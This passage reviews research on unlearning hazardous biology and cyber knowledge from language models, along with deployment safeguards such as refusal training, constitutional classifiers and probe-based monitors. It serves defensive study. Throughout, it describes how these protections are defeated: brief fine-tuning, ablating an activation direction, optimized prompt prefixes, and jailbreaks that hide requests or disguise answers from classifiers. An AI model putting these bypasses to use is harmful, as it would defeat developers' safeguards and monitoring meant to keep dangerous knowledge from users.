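RMU has several variants. One version of the WMDP paper describes a method called CUT, which uses a calculated direction instead of a random one. To calculate it, the researchers told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at, for instance, penetration testing, and in another that it was an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which uses a longer random target vector for text whose original activation vectors were longer.

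Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, has no fixed target. It requires only that the new activation on hazardous text be orthogonal (at right angles) to the old one, so that their cosine,

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖),

is zero. If the original activation was (3, 1), then (−1, 3) would do, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A retain term again holds activations on ordinary text in place. O'Brien and colleagues trained small added sets of weights at six layers to do this. The aim is to erase whatever a later layer could read from the activation by a simple linear calculation.

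### The early success on WMDP

The results in the WMDP paper made unlearning look like a practical remedy. Li and colleagues tested CUT on two open-weight chat models. All scores are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
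| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

Three older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them left the biology score at 45.2% and lowered the MMLU score by almost five points.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours on one graphics processor. That test used only one prompt from each subject, so it doesn't measure how reliably the model resists the attack.

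They conceded that anyone with the weights could still teach the model the hazardous material again. This seemed a limited concession at the time, but later researchers found that reteaching the material took almost no text, and that the text did not need to be about the hazard.

### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they trained one version of the same model with NPO and another with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. The table gives scores on hazardous biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

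| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

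The ten harmless examples came from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, so the answers must have survived in the weights, as with the recovery on ordinary web pages. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. Removing a direction from the activations, which changes no weights, brought the RMU model back to its original score. This makes sense because RMU pushes activations on all hazardous text in the same direction, so an attacker only has to cancel that push.

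NPO resisted the attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. Most of its scores under attack are near 46%, which a model could get by always choosing the longest answer, so the attacks may have recovered less knowledge than they appear to have. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 harmless examples undid the unlearning.

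In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test to distinguish a model recovering unlearned facts from a model being taught them again. They collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They had the model unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on four fifths (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing the date of a treaty does not help with the date of an unrelated earthquake, so any improvement on the held-out questions has to come from knowledge that was still in the model.

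They ran this on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Their measure was the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

The recovery of at least 88% mentioned earlier is this ratio, and it held even after they removed overlapping questions from WMDP. On the dates, the attack still recovered much of the forgotten material even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%.

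Only one result was more favorable to unlearning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, unlearning may work better on facts a customer recently added by fine-tuning than on virology the model learned from web data in pretraining, and researchers who test their methods on newly taught facts will overestimate how well those methods work.

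Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They saved eight versions of the model during each unlearning run, added one public model, and tested all 65 against five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering with the activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks were small, with listed settings of 1 to 50 steps on 64 to 400 passages, although their summary gives 16 steps as the limit. The table shows the best version from each method.

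| Method | Hazardous biology, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
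| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The best version was the one with the highest unlearning score, which is the drop in hazardous knowledge minus the drop in general ability, divided by the original model's margin over chance. Circuit breaking lowered the hazard score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, and the original margin was 0.45, so its unlearning score was (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1. By this measure circuit breaking was almost perfect, but tampering then returned the model to within five points of its original hazard score.

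A single fine-tuning step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the hazard score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

### Methods meant to survive tampering

Developers had already claimed that several methods in that table resist tampering. RepNoise replaces activations on hazardous text with something close to random noise. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during unlearning in whatever way best brings the hazardous answer back, and trains the model to withhold the answer anyway. ELM trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject, and PB&J removes the directions in the activations that matter most for the forget set and least for everything else. None of these methods prevented recovery in a model with 8 billion weights. The inventors of RepNoise and ELM helped run the comparison, so those two methods are unlikely to have failed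 because of poor setup.

TAR (tamper attack resistance) came closest to resisting fine-tuning. At each training step, the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than ten points, but the model could barely hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues declined to use TAR as a baseline, saying that it takes a lot of computation and is delicate. TAR also trains the model to withstand only the attacks that its developer thought to simulate. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's inventors could undo it by fine-tuning a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights.

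The same idea has a more general form, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, presents as a min-max problem. In a common version, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ), plus α L_retain(θ),

where F is high when the model does well on hazardous text and δ is any change to the weights no larger than ρ. The inner maximum stands for an attacker who makes the most damaging small change available. If F stays low for every such change, a short fine-tuning run should not bring the knowledge back. The survey reports that this kind of robustness extends to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The guarantee ends at ρ, however, and an attacker who trains for longer moves the weights further.

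Researchers continued to propose new methods in 2026. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* highlights the minor components of a model's representations, directions in which the activations vary little, but states that the reason unlearned models recover so quickly "remains poorly understood". Developers of new methods now test them against the attacks by Łucki and colleagues. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns toxic language rather than weapons, uses three of these attacks, including fine-tuning on 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set.

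Unlearning methods have done much worse in tests by outsiders than in tests by their inventors. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took unlearned models that other teams had trained, including those of Che and colleagues, and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions, holding some out for the test. Every method failed once the attackers had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). Deeb and Roger had found that RepNoise also failed after a wider search over training settings. An inventor who tries only one or two learning rates may miss one that defeats the method.

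This attack trained the model on real hazard questions, so it shows that the knowledge returned but doesn't prove that it had been there all along. The test also left out two unlearning methods from 2025 whose developers had not released models. Those methods may be better, but outsiders could not check.

There is little evidence from large models. Li and colleagues applied unlearning to a model with 34 billion weights, but the three main studies of relearning mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion. Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering in smaller models, and their results suggest that the gap between the two methods widens as models grow.

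### What a forget set can pick out

Even an unlearning method that removed everything it targeted would have to target the right knowledge. CUT kept Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and computer science but greatly reduced its scores on MMLU's introductory virology and computer security sections. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer security that might have protected those subjects. They used Wikipedia text instead because the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set and did not reteach the hazardous knowledge. The later attacks with harmless biology help explain that choice. A developer who wants to keep virology has to train on virology, and with current methods that restores the hazardous knowledge too.

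Facts are also easier to target than skills. Deeb and Roger's test depends on questions whose answers do not help with one another, and they point out that nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent pieces like these. Finding software vulnerabilities takes the same general skill as fixing them. Unlearning can make a model forget the names of attack tools, but a developer worried about cyberattacks is usually worried about the skill.

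Unlearning measured on one benchmark may also not fully carry over to other tests. Che and colleagues compared their 65 models' WMDP scores with their scores on a separate test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and found a correlation of 0.64. Models with lower WMDP scores tend to have less hazardous knowledge in general, but two models with the same score could still differ a good deal.

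### If outsiders cannot touch the weights

Defenders of unlearning can accept nearly all of this and still recommend unlearning for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Deeb and Roger themselves say that safety may not require removing information from the weights. Making the information hard to reach may be enough. Most of the attacks above require fine-tuning the model, cancelling a direction in its activations or deleting weights, and a user who can only type prompts can't do any of these.

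The table from Che and colleagues supports this reply. The best of their five prompt attacks raised the hazard score of the circuit-breaking model from 26% to 28%, and the scores of RepNoise and PB&J by one point each. Tampering raised all three scores to between 64% and 66%. On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did, so a developer can use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, and an extremely cautious one for circuit breaking.

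But an attacker who studies the defence can do better than a standard attack. GCG had failed against RMU in earlier tests, so Łucki and colleagues adapted it to find a prefix that keeps the model from recognizing the hazardous subject, which prevents RMU's distortion from starting. With that prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9%, regaining 70% of what unlearning had removed. They did not try anything similar on circuit breaking, so its 28% reflects only attacks that were not tailored to it. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that an existing attack, after a few simple changes, broke circuit-breaking models in 100% of attempts. The attack altered the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which a user of a hosted service cannot do, but it is another case where a defence stopped being robust once someone adapted the attack.

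The prefix attack has two limitations. The researchers needed the model's weights to find the prefix, and the prefix mainly restored the model's ability to choose the right letter on a multiple-choice test. The prefixes that recovered the most hazardous knowledge did not necessarily restore the model's ability to converse, and when one did, the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. Someone trying to build a weapon would need more than this. However, Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which an RMU model strongly resisted automated attacks but people jailbroke it with handwritten prompts, which takes only patience and an account.

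A developer also has to ask what unlearning adds to refusal training, which any commercial model will receive anyway. Under the optimized prefix, the refusal-trained model scored 49.0%, slightly lower than RMU. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different in kind from safety training. But their refusal-trained model lost eight points on MMLU, while RMU lost one. For a hosted model, then, RMU offers about the same protection as narrow refusal training with less damage to general ability. That is useful, but it falls well short of the original promise that a jailbroken model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal.

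Circuit breaking could also help the developer of a hosted model detect harmful requests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) finds that its effect on the activations is easy to detect. A developer could therefore use a probe to monitor for this effect and, when it occurs, stop the answer and tell the user that the request appears harmful. This would work whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

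### Circuit breaking on a filtered model

Unlearning can also help a developer who has already retrained on filtered data. A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text in its prompt. Circuit breaking responds to the activations that hazardous content produces, whether the content comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models and found that the two defences complement each other, with filtering providing the resistance to fine-tuning and circuit breaking providing some protection against hazardous text in the prompt.

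When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then supplied the hazardous text in the prompt, every defence they tested failed, including the combination. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the information that the filter took out. This attack still requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so the combined defence is more valuable on a hosted model than on one that anyone can download.

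## The case for unlearning followed by partial retraining

Fine-tuning easily undoes unlearning, and retraining from scratch is expensive. Some researchers propose combining unlearning with partial retraining. The developer applies unlearning to the dangerous capability, damages the entire network, and then trains it only until the useful abilities return. The researchers argue that this achieves much of the robustness of full retraining with part of the compute.

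### Why copying a safe model's outputs is not enough

The idea comes from the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a bilingual model learned to copy an English-only model's outputs but still regained its Korean quickly. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both copies had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

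Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability pᵥ and the student gives it qᵥ. Training minimizes the divergence between them,

KL = Σ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ),

which is zero when the two agree. The formula contains only outputs, so a student can reach zero with useful Korean machinery still sitting in its weights.

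A toy model with two weights shows how. Suppose skill in Korean is the product g × k, where k is stored knowledge and g is the connection that carries it to the output. A fluent model has g = 1 and k = 5. Training it to have no skill mostly reduces g, because a small change in g affects the product more than the same change in k. Once g reaches zero, the gradient on k is zero, and k stays close to 5. An attacker trains the model to restore the skill by minimizing (gk − 5)². The gradient on g is about −50. In a model that never learned Korean, with g = k = 0.1, it is about −1. Both models start with almost no visible skill, but the unlearned model recovers far faster. Real networks are much more complicated, but something similar probably happens in them.

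A developer has no English-only model to copy, since making one would require filtering the data and retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a student that started with random weights. The best version, unlearned by entropy maximization, had a loss of 12.38 on Korean, up from 3.47, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student saw Korean text during distillation but learned almost nothing from it, because the teacher's predictions on that text were close to noise.

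These students resisted fine-tuning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The attack on the language models used about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 steps, with ten learning rates, and counted the attacker's best result at each point. However, a poor teacher produced a less robust student. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Entropy maximization left 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more robust.

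### Damaging the network by a chosen amount

Distilling into random weights still means training a model from scratch. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), the method that Lee and colleagues built to reduce this cost, has three steps. The developer unlearns the capability, makes a damaged copy of the resulting model, and trains the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged one's outputs. The damaged weights are

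θ_noised = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. For a single weight of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2, the formula gives:

| α | New weight if β = 1 | New weight if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
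| 1 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

At α = 0 the weights don't change, and the developer has ordinary unlearning. At α = 0.5 half of each old weight remains. At α = 1 and β = 1 nothing remains of the old weights, and the developer is distilling into a fresh network. The main experiments used β = 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking the weights and very little from randomness. Across the values tested, α mattered much more than β.

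Distillation then restores the abilities that show in the teacher's outputs. The student regains its English because the teacher still predicts English well. Its Korean suffered the same damage, but the teacher's outputs provide nothing to rebuild it from.

To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues used a scale on which unlearning alone scores 0 and training on perfectly filtered data scores 1:

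robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the forgotten subject after a fine-tuning attack. They compared this with the number of training steps UNDO took, as a share of those needed for retraining. The language models had 100 million weights and the arithmetic models 300 million. On language, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At the strongest setting, they report that UNDO matched the robustness of filtering and retraining with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

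Both numbers are somewhat optimistic. The researchers stopped distilling once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, and the last few percent of a model's performance usually take a disproportionate amount of training. The arithmetic teacher's score on addition and subtraction had also already dropped from 87.5% to 79.5% during unlearning. Counting steps leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, which adds roughly a third to each step when teacher and student are the same size. As for the labels, Korean made up half the training data and is about as easy to tell from English as any subject could be, whereas virology is less common and less distinct.

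### The test on hazardous knowledge

The most realistic experiment used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion weights, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The original forget and retain texts differed in so many ways that an unlearning method could learn to tell them apart by style and then fail on the actual questions. Lee and colleagues therefore first had another model turn both sets into questions and answers, so that they differed mainly in subject.

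They then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no random noise, and attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of fine-tuning. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether it started from RMU or entropy maximization. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

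Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used to train the model, and more damage than α = 0.25 was beyond repair on that budget:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is what a model would get by guessing. In the smaller experiments, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's training data would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what the researchers used. Their explanation is plausible, but the strong version of UNDO has still never been shown to work on a real model. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a test on a model larger than Gemma-2-2B.

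### Whether the saving is worth having

UNDO needed about 30% of the compute of retraining to get halfway to filtering's robustness. Critics find this disappointing, because a remedy for a finished model would be far more attractive if it needed only 1%. A developer willing to spend half the compute of retraining might as well distil into a fresh network, which is more robust and doesn't depend on successfully repairing a damaged one.

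UNDO's defenders concede that 30% is still a lot of compute, but answer that developers previously had no option between shallow unlearning and a full new training run. They also expect the figure to fall. In these experiments, distilling a fresh model took about as many steps as pretraining it, and a large developer may have a faster method. A small UNDO run could also test whether the unlearned teacher is good enough before the developer starts a full distillation.

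Their best argument is that developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, to make them cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it would add very little cost. The large model would still contain the hazardous knowledge, so this suits a developer who wants to release the small model and keep the large one on its own servers.

The other dispute is whether unlearning needs fewer labels than filtering. An RMU model goes wrong mainly on text it recognizes as hazardous, so distilling it is a lot like using it as a filter. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same small set of labelled examples and run it over the training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did. On this view, labelling only 0.01% of the data is no advantage over filtering, because filtering doesn't require people to label the whole collection either.

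A developer can test an unlearned teacher before distilling it, but can see a filter's effect only after training. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that a classifier that scored well on test documents produced a useless filter. But a teacher that refuses to help with a weapon may still predict virology papers well, and the student will learn from those predictions. The developer therefore needs to test the teacher on the kind of text used for distillation, which is much like checking a classifier.

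Both sides expect more selective methods to do better than damaging every weight equally. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers some evidence from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. At most, the attack restored the hazardous knowledge lost after unlearning first disrupted general performance by 0.1%. If this result holds up, a careful enough unlearning method might need no retraining. However, several methods in the previous section also looked robust until outsiders tried more attacks.

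### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A simpler way to retrain partially is to load a checkpoint from before the model learned the hazardous material and continue training on filtered data. The amount of compute this saves depends on how late that material first appears. If n hazardous documents are scattered at random through training, the first one comes, on average, 1/(n + 1) of the way through. With 999 documents, that is after 0.1% of the run. Web data contains far more than 999 documents on dangerous biology, so the last clean checkpoint would be almost at the start of training.

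*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that restarting training from a checkpoint can remove examples exactly but seldom saves much work. The system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate throughout training. To delete some examples, it loads the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, after a random 5% deletion, the result matched a separate reference run in every bit, which is a strong guarantee that the deleted text had no influence on the repeated training. The method only works if the developer kept the records from the start, and scattered deletions forced the system to repeat nearly everything. The experiments also ran on single graphics processors, where exact repetition is much easier than across the thousands used in a frontier training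 run.

A developer who has ordinary checkpoints and doesn't need an exact result could restart from 40% of the way through training and redo the remaining 60%. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights and says that checkpoint methods are impractical once a model is finished, which is too sweeping for such a developer. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering from the 40% point was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. UNDO claims nearly full robustness for a similar amount of compute, although the two results come from different subjects and attacks.

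Restarting makes more sense when the hazardous text was added late and in one block, such as a batch of specialist papers in mid-training. The developer can then repeat only mid-training, without the papers. This removes what the model learned from them but leaves anything it learned from the web in pretraining.

### Keeping the knowledge where it can be deleted

All these methods take a lot of compute because hazardous knowledge is spread throughout the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried to confine it during training to a chosen group of weights that they could delete afterward. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, blocking or reducing the updates that hazardous text made to the original neurons in those layers. They then deleted the extra neurons and fine-tuned the model briefly on harmless text to repair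 the damage.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every block of the network and treats text in three ways:

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Updated | Frozen |
| Labelled harmless | Set to zero | Updated |
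| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |

In the method shown in the middle row, the developer trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, then permanently sets those weights to zero.

A developer who has labels for hazardous text could filter it out, so routing is worth using only if it works better than filtering when the labels miss some of that text. It seems to, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about virology, they help the model predict unlabelled virology text too. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they tend to learn less about the subject.

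Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by removing Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Leakage after removal also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

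They then used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it until it matched an unfiltered model again. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles (the broad filter). A model trained without only the biology articles (the narrow filter) took 325 steps, and one treated with RMU took 50. Masking kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, and required about 5–6% extra compute. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly weaker overall, since in the later stages of fine-tuning it behaved much like the model with the narrow filter.

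The early test on virology is less impressive. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to reserved neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on hazardous biology. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. This suggests the knowledge was partly localized, but the increase is far too small to show that the model had lost it.

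Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model with 800 million weights separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaces five runs on differently filtered data. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and this match held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The model also resisted fine-tuning attacks much better than an unlearned one, but the attacks used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

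Gradient routing may also work in larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using it in fine-tuning at 32 billion weights and in reinforcement learning at 8 billion, though the aim was to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge learned in pretraining.

None of this works on a model that a developer has already trained in the ordinary way, because the developer has to reserve the weights and choose the subjects before pretraining starts. If biology has its own module and the model fails its biology test, the developer can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved researchers, without another training run. But if the model fails a hacking test and nobody set cybersecurity apart, the developer still needs UNDO or full retraining.

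## The case for keeping the model and guarding its use

A developer that runs a dangerous model on its own servers can leave the weights as they are and control who uses the model and for what. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, favour this remedy because legitimate users keep the abilities they need. The developer can also strengthen the safeguards after release without repeating pretraining.

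Safeguards also let a developer offer different users different abilities from one set of weights. OpenAI asked its Astra model to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show an attacker could use a software flaw. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted security workers. A developer who had kept the skill out by filtering the training data, or removed it by unlearning, would need a second model for those workers.

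### Training the model to refuse

Developers stack several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI draws its examples from real and invented conversations, and includes jailbreaks. It also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky.

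OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the other safeguards off. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts on high-risk biology and 91.5% of those on cyberattacks, compared with 5.8% and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons exaggerate the progress because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's own scores are more informative, since half the prompts came from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training. But about one in twelve cyberattack prompts still worked, so refusal training needs other safeguards behind it.

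### Classifiers that read the conversation

Classifiers check both what users ask and what the guarded model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list permits high-school chemistry, for instance, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on each subject. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, wrap some of them in known jailbreaks, and use them to train the classifiers. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

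One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as that probability passes a threshold, so a user may see a harmless opening but not what follows.

Sharma and colleagues tested a guarded prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people made serious attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

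The classifiers reduced the success rate far more than refusal training did. On a sample of the testers' prompts, refusal training reduced the rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but the people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked this version.

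### Cheaper classifiers and better attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers hid requests in harmless-looking text, or had the model answer in disguised language that a classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This large difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

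The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. It was harder to fool than the older pair of classifiers but needed 50% more compute. To reduce the compute needed, they added a first check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

The cheapest first check is a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. If h is the list of activations for a token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

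p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

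The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the older classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
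| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not of the guarded model's. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the earlier study, the final system adds less than 1%. This large saving weakens the objection that good classifiers take too much compute to run on every conversation.

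The evidence that the final system is also more robust is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is not a clear improvement because the two-stage system's rate would have produced one or two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in the bounty program had not found one in the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that experts would fail to find one. The outside groups that attacked various versions of the classifiers include the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organization FAR.AI.

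### Watching accounts

A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, so developers also look for patterns across conversations. At OpenAI, an account that is flagged often enough gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter refusal boundary, or suspend or ban the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by end user so OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the business's other users.

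Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks. These can be slower and more thorough than classifiers that run while the model is answering, but they can detect misuse only after it has happened. They are useful for identifying the user and the weakness the developer needs to fix.

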